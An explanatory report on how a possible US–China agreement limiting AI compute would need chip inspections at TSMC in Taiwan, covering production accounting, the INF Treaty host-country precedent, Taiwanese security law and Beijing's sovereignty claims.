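# Taiwan's political status and the inspection of TSMC under a US–China agreement on AI compute

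## Why counting AI chips leads to factories in Taiwan

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. An elected government in Taipei, formally the Republic of China (ROC), runs its courts, borders and armed forces. The government of the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing claims the island but has never governed it. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier but has had no diplomatic relations with Taipei since 1979. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based on the island, makes chips that other companies design, including most of the processors used in today's leading AI systems.

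Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have proposed that governments limit, count or monitor the chips used to train and run it. The United States and China have no such agreement, and neither government has published a plan for one. If they negotiate one, they will need to know how many AI chips there are, and most of the factories where the chips could be counted are in Taiwan, whose political status the two governments describe differently.

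### What an agreement would limit, and how anyone would check

The proposals differ in what they would restrict. Some would cap the computing used to train a single AI model, measured as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Others would limit the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in operations per second, since a fast enough cluster could finish a forbidden training run quickly. Some would also cap the number of AI chips that factories may make, or bar their sale to countries outside the agreement. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells to data centres.

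The simplest check needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This works only for the chips a government has declared. If it declares 900,000 and the inspectors count 900,000, it could still own another 100,000 in buildings it left off the list.

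Satellites could find the larger of those buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at sites drawing about 10 megawatts, roughly the load of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and expect that the method might fail below it. The 100,000 missing chips would fit into a dozen or so buildings under that size. The paper also reports that Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, located sites holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch was looking only for big sites, so a determined intelligence service would do better than 15%. Epoch traced more of the chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller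 known companies and owners it could not identify.

Both papers therefore recommend starting the count earlier, at the point of manufacture, and checking it as an auditor checks a warehouse's stock. The number of chips made in a year should equal the number now in declared data centres, plus those in transit, in storage, broken or scrapped. If the totals don't match, inspectors know that chips are unaccounted for, even if they haven't found where they are hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip is registered when it is made and watched until it reaches a monitored site, no new chips can reach hidden sites. Inspectors then have to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, whereas without the register they would have to keep searching indefinitely.

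Scher and Thiergart give two more reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many separate data centres, so a violator would not need to build anything conspicuous. The chip supply chain also has few companies at each critical step.

An inspector would need more than a factory's shipping totals, because a manufacturer could hide chips by underreporting its yield, the share of processors that work. Chips are made on circular silicon wafers, each carrying many copies of the processor, and some copies always fail. If each wafer has room for 60 large processors, a thousand wafers give 60,000 candidates, of which 48,000 work at a yield of 80% and 42,000 at 70%. A manufacturer that achieved 80% but reported 70% would have 6,000 working chips that appear in no record. To detect this, an inspector would need to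 see how many wafers went in, how many processors passed their tests and what happened to the failures. Chipmakers count yields among their most closely guarded figures, so host consent, meaning permission from the government that controls the place inspected, would have to come with some protection for trade secrets.

Production accounting covers only chips made after the agreement begins, so the 20.2 million chips that already exist would have to be declared, and perhaps checked against old sales and production records. It also covers only the factories that take part. China has its own chipmakers, and an agreement that counted TSMC's output but not theirs would miss much of China's compute.

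Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals, including the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) issued in November 2025. Six of the eight include tracking chips from production, and three include factory inspections. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, and they expressly leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. This omission matters more for factories in Taiwan than it would for factories in the United States, because Taiwan's sovereignty is disputed.

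### From a design in California to a server

Following a single processor through production shows how much of the work happens in Taiwan. One example is Nvidia's current generation, sold as the Vera Rubin platform.

Nvidia's engineers do much of the chip design in the United States. They send the design to Taiwan as a set of files, so there are no chips to count yet. TSMC turns the files into masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and prints the pattern onto silicon wafers in a chip factory, or fab. This requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. After some months of processing, the wafers hold finished processor dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic.

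An AI company can't use a bare die. The die needs high-bandwidth memory beside it, stacks of memory chips that can supply data quickly enough. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory, so most of it comes from outside Taiwan. In advanced packaging, machines mount the memory and dies side by side on a common base and wire them into one working AI chip. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). After testing, manufacturers build the chips into circuit boards, servers and racks. Taiwanese firms do much of this work, though several also run assembly plants in Mexico and the United States.

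Taiwan does most of the mask-making, processor fabrication and advanced packaging, much of the testing, and some of the server assembly. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes an industry of more than 300 companies on the island that covers the entire sequence, with companies close enough to one another to solve manufacturing problems together. The work is done in much the same places whichever company designs the chip. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and its competitor AMD depends on Taiwan-based companies for packaging and server assembly. OpenAI designed its own chip with the American firm Broadcom and chose TSMC to manufacture it.

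The Stimson Center puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at about 90%, but cites no source. This differs slightly from TSMC's share, since TSMC also has one fab running in Arizona and more planned. The figure is only a stand-in for AI chips because it covers all advanced processors, including those in phones. Koopmanschap and Barten give no percentage, but they say that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and that its CoWoS packaging has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Packaging may matter as much to an inspector as fabrication, because that is when the chips first become recognisable as AI chips, and after it they no longer pass through a small number of buildings.

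TSMC's most advanced AI chips go overwhelmingly to American designers and their customers. American export controls keep the best of them out of China, and Beijing is moving away from Taiwanese supply. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign factories, including TSMC's. Beijing would therefore learn a good deal from a count in Taiwan about the computing power of the United States and its partners, while Washington would learn much less about China's. This gives Beijing the stronger interest in seeing the records, but Taipei would find Chinese inspectors the hardest to admit.

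### Who governs Taiwan, who claims it and what Washington recognised

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when forces of the Republic of China (ROC) took over the island. The ROC, then the government of all China, lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taipei, while the Communists founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing. For decades, each government claimed to be the only lawful one for the whole country. The wartime and post-war texts did not settle Taiwan's status. According to Mint's *The geopolitics of a post-APEC world* (2026), an opinion column, the Allied communiqué from Cairo in 1943 promised the island to the ROC, the Potsdam Proclamation of 1945 repeated the promise, and Japan gave Taiwan up in the San Francisco treaty of 1951 without naming a recipient. Neither Chinese government attended the San Francisco conference. The PRC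 has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971, under General Assembly Resolution 2758.

Beijing maintains that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government, a position it calls the one-China principle. It has not ruled out using force to take control of the island. Taipei responds that the people of Taiwan must decide their own future, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

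Washington's one-China policy is often confused with Beijing's one-China principle because the names are similar. Until the end of 1978 the United States recognised the ROC as the government of China. On 1 January 1979, under a joint communiqué with Beijing, it instead recognised the PRC as the sole legal government of China and acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The choice of verbs was deliberate, because recognising a government is a legal act, while acknowledging a position only notes that someone holds it. Washington has never said that the position is correct, nor has it recognised Taiwan as a state.

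American officials are still careful with their wording, and say that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. Beijing would like them to say that they oppose it, which would commit Washington to an outcome. In September 2026, Taiwan's foreign ministry objected when Chinese officials pressed for "oppose". All three governments would scrutinize a clause in a compute agreement just as closely if it described where a factory is.

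After Washington dropped recognition, it still had to manage trade, travel, loans and arms sales with Taiwan. Congress provided for this in the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries, states or governments also apply to Taiwan, despite the lack of recognition. The Act also provides for the sale of defensive arms to Taiwan, but takes no position on who is sovereign over the island.

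The Act relies on the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) for dealings between the two sides. AIT is legally a private non-profit corporation in the District of Columbia, but the State Department funds and largely staffs it. Its counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. The two offices do the work of embassies and sign agreements that two governments would otherwise sign. They were the named parties to a 2023 trade agreement, for example. The Secretary of State must send Congress the text of any agreement that AIT makes. If Washington wanted Taipei's written consent to inspections at TSMC, AIT and TECRO would be the obvious signatories. However, Beijing objects to any official dealings between the United States and Taiwan and would be unlikely to regard the channel as neutral.

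Taiwan can also endorse an arrangement without joining it. In December 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica Declaration, a statement on secure supply chains for AI whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Stimson Center notes that Taiwan, perhaps the most indispensable partner, is not a signatory. Taiwan endorsed the declaration's aims in a separate joint statement with the United States in January 2026.

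Whoever drafted a compute agreement would have to choose among three descriptions of Taiwan:

- If the text names Taiwan as a separate party, Beijing gives up its claim to be the only government that can speak for the island, and would very probably refuse to sign.
- If the text treats the factories as standing on Chinese territory, Taipei loses its say over its own most valuable industry, and Washington abandons the position it has held since 1979.
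- If the text does not mention Taiwan, the cost falls on the inspectors, because the only government able to let them in has promised them nothing.

Not mentioning Taiwan has worked better than any other approach in diplomacy between the US and China. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* reported that the official American summary left Taiwan out, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. Leaving Taiwan out is harder in an inspection agreement than in a fact sheet, because the agreement has to state which buildings the inspectors may enter.

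### What the two governments have discussed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on a state visit the same week, and by the end of the visit the two sides had agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and said the next round would be in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

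Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest public description of the agenda in a speech on 10 November, which is covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. None of these measures requires either government to count the other's chips.

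Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety to keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Xi urged Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The account does not connect the two subjects. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that the White House had not yet issued its own account, and that the Chinese one contained no binding agreement on AI.

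Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Press coverage of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no other session of the dialogue that month, so it is unclear whether the promised November round was held separately.

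Chips did come up between the two governments that autumn, as a trade dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and two Chinese ministries protested. The dispute is over what China may buy or rent. A compute agreement would instead concern how many chips each side makes and holds, and no published account of the talks mentions either government proposing to exchange those figures.

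Taiwan was also on the agenda, again for other reasons. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, reported before the September summit that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Such remarks give Taipei reason to fear that its interests could become part of a larger bargain, and it would consider any American request for access to TSMC with that in mind.

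As of late November 2026, no agreement provides for inspecting a chip factory in Taiwan, China or the United States, and no public record shows the US and Chinese governments discussing one. Private talks may have gone further. The only substantive commitment on AI that officials have described is the promise about military operations, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

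## The case for treating Taipei as the government that must consent

An inspector would need permission to enter Taiwan, access to the TSMC fab, and production records that the company has strong commercial reasons to keep secret. Taipei controls the airport, and only its courts and ministries can order TSMC to admit the inspector and hand over the records. Only its police could protect the inspector from a hostile crowd or arrest a manager who falsified the records. Neither Beijing nor Washington has officials on the island with any of these powers, so neither could keep a promise to give the other access to the fabs.

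This argument rests on control. Beijing cannot at present let inspectors into TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, and that is true even if Taiwan belongs to the PRC. The legal argument, by contrast, depends on Taiwan's status. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a third state without its consent, but the rule applies to states, and Beijing denies that Taiwan is one.

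### How the INF Treaty dealt with other countries' territory

The closest model in arms control is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to admit each other's inspectors. Many of the missiles and their support sites were in other countries. The American ones were in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and the Soviet Union had sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. None of these seven governments was a party to the treaty, yet Soviet or American officers would be inspecting military sites on their territory.

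A British minister told Parliament that Britain would stay out of the treaty but make separate agreements with both powers "to safeguard our sovereignty and security" (Hansard).

The five western host countries signed their agreement with the United States in Brussels, three days after the treaty was signed. Under the agreement, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), the hosts agreed to admit and help Soviet inspectors but took on none of the treaty's other obligations, and the United States alone was responsible to the Soviet Union for the American sites.

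Moscow gave Washington its list of inspectors, and Washington passed the list to the hosts. A host had 15 days to object to anyone with a criminal record or a past expulsion. If it objected, Washington had to block that person. The host had 25 days to issue visas, valid for at least two years. When Moscow filed a flight plan for a visit, the host had 90 minutes to approve it. The host also waived customs duties on the team's equipment, gave the inspectors diplomatic immunity, and had to get them to the site within nine hours of Moscow naming it.

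The hosts also kept a good deal of control. Their laws stayed in force except where the agreement provided otherwise. They could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything unconnected with the inspection, choose the route from the airport, disqualify an inspector who broke the rules, and ask for a briefing afterwards. According to Hansard, Britain also had the right to put its own people on the team escorting the inspectors. Washington promised to get the hosts' express agreement before accepting any change to the inspection rules that directly affected them. Inspections in Britain covered only two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth, according to Hansard (1988).

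The hosts then made a separate arrangement with Moscow. On 21 December 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, wrote to the Soviet ambassador that Britain would grant the inspection rights once the Soviet Union undertook to comply strictly with the inspection rules on British territory. The ambassador gave that undertaking the same day. The two letters, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991), state that together they form an agreement between the two governments. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) describes the same procedure in the Eastern bloc, where Washington exchanged notes with East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

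Britain therefore had promises from both the United States and the Soviet Union. If a Soviet inspector misbehaved at Greenham Common, Britain could complain to the Soviet Union in its own right, without asking the United States to do it.

Germany also had a status dispute, because West Germany had never accepted that East Germany was a foreign country. This did not hinder the inspections, since Washington and Moscow each had diplomatic relations with both German governments and could write to either. Taiwan's case differs because China would be both a party to the agreement and the rival claimant.

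### Where the model fails

Beijing will not exchange notes with Taipei as one government with another, because under the one-China principle there is no second government. To do so, it would have to ask permission to enter a place it regards as its own province and promise to respect that place's laws.

A partial exception is the channel between two nominally private bodies, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and the mainland's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, which signed more than 20 agreements from 2008 to 2015 on matters such as flights, trade and crime. Beijing used this channel while Taiwan's president accepted a one-China formula, and suspended contact in 2016 after a president who did not accept it took office. The agreements show that Beijing can tolerate a document that Taipei has in effect approved, but only on political terms that the current president, Lai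 Ching-te, does not accept.

Even without this dispute, the INF model would fit badly. The missiles were American property under American command, so Washington could agree to their inspection. It does not have the same authority over TSMC's production records, because TSMC is a Taiwanese company operating under Taiwanese law. The INF host countries also agreed only to visits of 24 hours, which could be extended by eight. The treaty allowed permanent monitoring only at factories in Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah, both on the parties' own territory. Checking a chipmaker's yields would need something closer to permanent monitoring. Taipei would therefore have to grant more access than any INF host did, and the inspecting power will not make Taipei any promise in return.

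The American half of the model could still work, because AIT and TECRO could sign a text close to the Brussels agreement, with the same provisions on entry, immunity, escorts and amendments. Taipei would have less need for a note from Beijing if the inspectors were American or came from a third country. With Chinese inspectors, it would have to rely on Washington to pass on its complaints.

### What Taiwanese law would require

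Taiwan's immigration rules treat Chinese officials differently from foreign ones. The National Immigration Agency's *Immigration Reference Guide for Civil Carriers* (2020) sorts arrivals into Taiwan's own nationals, residents of Hong Kong and Macao, mainland Chinese, and foreigners. The main statute on mainland visitors, Taiwan's *Act Governing Relations Between Peoples of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland* (2003), usually called the Cross-Strait Act, refers to a "Taiwan Area" and a "Mainland Area", and its stated purpose is to manage dealings "before national unification". Taiwan's own law therefore does not treat the PRC as a foreign country.

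Mainland visitors need a permit from Taipei. Under the National Immigration Agency's *Regulations Governing Permits for Hong Kong and Macao*, Taipei may refuse entry even to Hong Kong and Macao residents if they work for mainland government or military bodies. An ordinary entry permit does not give the holder diplomatic immunity, so Taipei would very probably have to pass a new law to give Chinese inspectors the protection that Soviet inspectors had in Britain.

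Once inside, any inspector would be subject to Taiwan's National Security Act. The 2022 text (*國家安全法*, Laws and Regulations Database) protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies", those whose loss would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or the economy. Acquiring such a secret for an outside power by theft, fraud, coercion or other improper means carries five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, about US$3 million. The same penalty applies to someone who holds the secret legitimately but copies, uses or discloses it without authorisation. If an employee commits the offence at work, the court can fine the company too.

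The government published its first list of 22 protected technologies in December 2023. Chuang and Lin report in *Taiwan to ban 22 national core key technologies from illegal outflow* that the list includes processes for chips at 14 nanometres and below and some kinds of advanced packaging. AI chips use processes well below 14 nanometres, so the list covers the two stages of production that an inspector would most want to see.

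The Act names foreign countries alongside the mainland, so it would also apply to an American inspector. According to Broughan's *Taiwan Just Invoked National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*, Taiwanese authorities invoked it in late 2025 over allegations that a former TSMC executive had taken confidential information to a large US competitor.

On its face, though, the Act does not forbid an inspection. The offences depend on improper means or a lack of authorisation, and TSMC could authorise an inspector to see its own secrets. The authorisation would have to be precise, because an inspector allowed only to read yield figures on the premises could commit a crime under the Act by sending them to Beijing. It is also unclear whether a yield figure or a wafer count is a core-technology secret, since a competitor could not learn how to make the chip from either. The cabinet could clarify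 this, because it announces the list of core technologies and sends it to the legislature only for the record.

Another workaround would be for TSMC's engineers to take the records to China and answer questions there, but some of them would need official permission. Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations* explains that anyone who has worked on core technology with substantial government funding in the past three years must get approval from a government committee before travelling to the mainland.

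The legislature would probably also have a say. Taiwan's constitution gives it the power to approve treaties, and an agreement that granted immunities or forced companies to disclose records would be hard to present as routine administration. The Brussels agreement likewise took effect only after each government had completed its own constitutional procedures. If Taipei made the agreement directly with Beijing, approval could be much harder to get. Since 2019, the Cross-Strait Act has required a supermajority in the legislature and a national referendum for any political agreement with the mainland. Opponents would certainly argue that chip inspection is political and falls under this rule, though supporters could call it a technical matter.

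### Why TSMC could not consent on its own

It might seem simpler to leave Taipei out and sign a contract with TSMC. The company already opens its factories to customers' auditors, and most of its revenue comes from American firms that Washington can influence. TSMC could let inspectors in, show them the wafer logs and authorise them to see its secrets.

TSMC cannot, however, issue an entry permit, protect an inspector from prosecution, or answer for other companies. Independent Taiwanese firms such as ASE, the world's largest chip packaging and testing company, handle some of the later production steps, and an auditor would need their figures too to check that the totals match. TSMC's records also contain its customers' secrets, which it has a duty to keep confidential. Nvidia's order volumes, for example, are as sensitive to Nvidia as yields are to TSMC.

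A voluntary arrangement would also be weakest when inspectors suspected TSMC of hiding chips, because they would be relying on the company's goodwill. A government can require true records by law and prosecute anyone who falsifies them. Taipei could also stop the arrangement by tightening the core-technology rules or refusing the next permit, and a contract with TSMC would give neither Washington nor Beijing a remedy.

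### What Taipei says it wants

Taipei's fullest recent statement on AI is an article by the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* on 3 November 2026. UDN's *投書國際期刊！林佳龍直指美國「AI雄心」有賴台灣* describes it in detail. Lin argues that the United States cannot beat China in AI on its own. He writes that Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and assembles about 90% of the servers that support the world's AI economy. He wants democracies to cooperate more closely on supply chains so that they depend less on China.

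Lin was also answering Trump's repeated complaint that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry (Voice of America, 2026). Lin replied that Taiwan had sustained America's technological lead and that both sides had gained from dividing the work. When asked for a response, the State Department praised Taiwan as a trading partner and welcomed TSMC's latest investment in Arizona.

The article does offer cooperation on AI safety. Lin writes that safety depends on the hardware as well as the model, and that Taiwan could work with the United States on cybersecurity, testing standards and trustworthy manufacturing. This is the closest Taipei has come in public to discussing inspection, but Lin's proposed partners are the United States and its allies, and UDN's account mentions no limits on chips, no inspectors and no agreement with China. An American audit of chip counts would be a small extension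 of cooperation on trustworthy manufacturing. Sharing the results with Beijing would be a much larger one.

A limit on AI chips could also conflict with Taipei's aims. Lin's case for supporting Taiwan is that America needs more chips than anyone but Taiwan can make. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit production, TSMC would lose sales, and Taipei would have a weaker case for American support. Taipei might therefore object to the agreement even if the inspections were carefully designed.

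Taiwan's parties differ on relations with Beijing, and neither main party appears to have taken a public position on inspections at TSMC. Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) holds that Taiwan and the PRC are not subordinate to each other. The Kuomintang (KMT), which governed China before 1949, favours more dialogue with Beijing and accepts the "1992 Consensus", which it interprets as an agreement that there is one China and that each side may define what that means. Since the 2024 election, the KMT and a smaller ally, the Taiwan People's Party, have together had enough seats to outvote the DPP in the legislature.

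Inspection would be politically difficult for both the DPP and the KMT. A DPP government would find it easier to sign an agreement with Washington and harder to admit anyone from Beijing. A KMT government could probably reopen the cross-strait channel, but the party has attacked TSMC's expansion in Arizona as a giveaway. In 2025 Ma Ying-jeou, a former KMT president, compared the investment to paying Trump protection money. Opening TSMC's records under American pressure would invite the same attack. Because the DPP holds the presidency but not the legislature, Lai could sign an agreement and then fail to get it approved.

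### The silicon shield and the Six Assurances

These positions draw on an idea that the journalist Craig Addison named the "silicon shield" a quarter of a century ago. The idea is that Taiwan's chips protect it because a war would cut off supplies that both China and America need. The threat to China's own economy should deter Beijing, and the threat to America's supply should give Washington a reason to intervene.

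The first of these effects is probably weakening as China buys less from TSMC. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that Beijing could destroy America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI by taking Taiwan, which would give Beijing a motive to attack. Templeman (2026) doubts the shield for a different reason. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has always seen Taiwan primarily as a matter of sovereignty and its own legitimacy. If he is right, chips never had much influence on whether Beijing would attack.

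The American half of the shield looks stronger for now. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that wafers from TSMC's Arizona plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and he rejected rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). But dependence can cause resentment as well as loyalty. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable* warns that others can use the island's strength in chips as leverage against it, to apply political pressure and extract costly concessions.

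Taipei's greater fear is that Washington will trade away Taiwan's interests without asking. Before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Bernard and Feith complained that people often described Taiwan as "one more negotiable item" on a crowded agenda. A compute agreement would add a subject to that agenda that involves something Beijing wants in Taiwan.

Taipei's main protection against such a trade is the Six Assurances, a set of American promises. In July 1982, while the Reagan administration was negotiating with Beijing over arms sales to Taiwan, it told Taipei that it had not set a date for ending the sales and had not agreed to consult Beijing about them or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It also said that its position on sovereignty over Taiwan had not changed, and that it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate with Beijing.

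Three of these bear directly on a compute agreement. Any text that describes the factories as being on Chinese territory would conflict with the assurance on sovereignty. If American officials carried proposals back and forth about which Chinese inspectors Taipei would admit, it would be hard to deny that they were mediating. Threatening Taipei until it negotiated access with Beijing would break the sixth assurance. Pressing Taipei to sign an agreement with Washington alone would not breach that assurance's wording, though Taipei might see little difference if Beijing had asked for the agreement.

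The assurances are weaker than a treaty. Congress endorsed them in a 2016 resolution but never made them a law that courts could enforce against a president. Trump's willingness to bargain with arms sales has already strained them, and the Taipei Times (2026) described Lai's anniversary address in May as damage control. Such bargaining may not breach the promise about consulting Beijing, but Taipei would be unwise to rely on the assurances alone when deciding whether to admit inspectors.

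### Whether Taipei could refuse

If Washington asked for access, Taipei could ask for a lot in return. It could start with the terms in the Brussels agreement: a veto over individual inspectors, its own officials on the escort team, a full briefing after each visit, Taiwanese law in force throughout, and no change to the inspection rules without its agreement. Taipei would probably also want two things that the INF hosts did not need: a non-prejudice clause on its status, and a written commitment that arms deliveries will not depend on Beijing's satisfaction with the inspections. It might also ask for tariff relief or a role in the body that runs the agreement, although it has accepted less than full membership before, as with Pax Silica. Taipei also has reason to be cautious about how long inspectors stay, since anyone who spends months inside a fab may pick up process know-how worth more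 to a competitor than a chip count.

Washington could put pressure on Taipei through trade as well as arms sales. ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) reports that the American trade deficit with Taiwan passed $147.6 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The deficit gives Trump a grievance and a target for tariffs. Tariffs have already helped to move investment. Earlier in 2026, Taiwan agreed to invest more in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and ASE's chief operating officer said of shifting production abroad, "I don't think we have a choice", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

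The United States can also impose rules on TSMC without going through Taipei, which is the most serious objection to the claim that nothing can happen without Taipei's consent. TSMC's fabs rely on American equipment and software. In 2020 Washington used this dependence to write an export rule that forced TSMC to stop making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It could write another that required TSMC to report its output of AI chips. Such a rule might produce a fairly good count, but Washington would be relying on TSMC's own reports unless US officials could enter the fabs to check them, which would still require Taipei's consent.

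Tariff pressure would not legally void Taipei's consent, because the Vienna Convention invalidates treaties obtained by the threat or use of force and has no equivalent rule for tariffs, but it could make that consent unreliable. An unwilling government could take its full 25 days to process every visa, interpret the trade-secret rules strictly, or let the agreement stall in the legislature. Refusing openly would be harder for Taipei because it presents itself as a responsible supplier. Its deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, told the same trade show, "We use technology to connect with the world, not to control it." If Taipei blocked an agreement that both great powers described as necessary for AI safety, Beijing could use the refusal as an argument against it.

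If Belgium had refused Soviet inspectors in 1987, the United States could in principle have taken its missiles home and destroyed them there. Nobody can move TSMC's fabs, and the plants in Arizona are years from replacing them. If Taipei refused, inspectors could not independently check most of the world's new AI chips where they are made. The United States and China could still exchange declarations, or count the chips after they left the island. But Beijing, which has the most to learn from a count in Taiwan, would then have a reason to keep inspectors out of China's own fabs.

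## Beijing's case that the factories stand on Chinese territory

In Beijing's view, TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu and Tainan stand in a Chinese province, and the authorities in Taipei are one side of a civil war that never formally ended. A foreign government that wanted to inspect the fabs would therefore need the PRC's permission, regardless of who controls access to them.

### The argument from succession

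Beijing set out this position most fully in *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*, a 2022 white paper from its Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office. Its central legal argument is that the PRC inherited Taiwan as the successor to the ROC, which it replaced as China's government in 1949. On this account, China had recovered Taiwan from Japan in 1945, as the Allies had promised at Cairo and Potsdam, and the change of government left China the same subject of international law with the same territory. The white paper rejects the 1951 San Francisco treaty as illegal and invalid because the PRC had no part in drafting or signing it.

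Beijing's argument assumes that the 1945 handover transferred sovereignty over Taiwan as well as administration, and that the ROC ended as a state in 1949. Others dispute both premises. Washington takes no position on the first. Taipei rejects the second, replying that the ROC never ended and that the PRC has never governed Taiwan.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, wrote the claim into domestic law in the *Anti-Secession Law* (2005). Article 2 states that the mainland and Taiwan both belong to one China. Article 3 makes unification an internal affair in which no outside force may interfere. Article 8 requires the state to use "non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" if Taiwan secedes in fact, if a major incident occurs that would entail secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. The article does not define a major incident. If an inspection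 agreement named Taiwan as a state, Beijing would probably not treat it as a major incident, but Chinese officials would certainly discuss it as one.

Article 7 is more accommodating and provides for talks between the two sides "on an equal footing", on subjects including Taipei's political status and how much room Taiwan should have to operate internationally. Chinese law therefore allows Taiwan to take part in some international arrangements if Taipei first settles the terms with Beijing. But Beijing makes such talks conditional on Taipei accepting the 1992 Consensus. On 21 January 2026 a Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman, Peng Qing'en, called the consensus the political foundation of cross-strait relations, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Lai's government does not accept it, so such talks cannot take place for now.

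None of these texts mentions chips, but under them an agreement between Washington and Taipei to inspect a fab would be an intrusion into Chinese affairs, even if Beijing wanted the inspections.

### What Resolution 2758 says

Chinese officials usually support the claim with United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758. The resolution, adopted on 25 October 1971, does not contain the word "Taiwan". In it, the Assembly restored the PRC's rights at the UN and accepted its delegates as China's "only legitimate representatives" there. It also expelled the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, the ROC's president, from the UN and all related organisations.

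The white paper says the resolution settled the matter "once and for all". It argues that China has one seat, which covers the whole country, including Taiwan, so there can be no "two Chinas" at the UN. It adds that UN lawyers have described Taiwan as a province of China with no separate status. On this reading, Taiwan has no right to join any organisation whose membership is limited to sovereign states.

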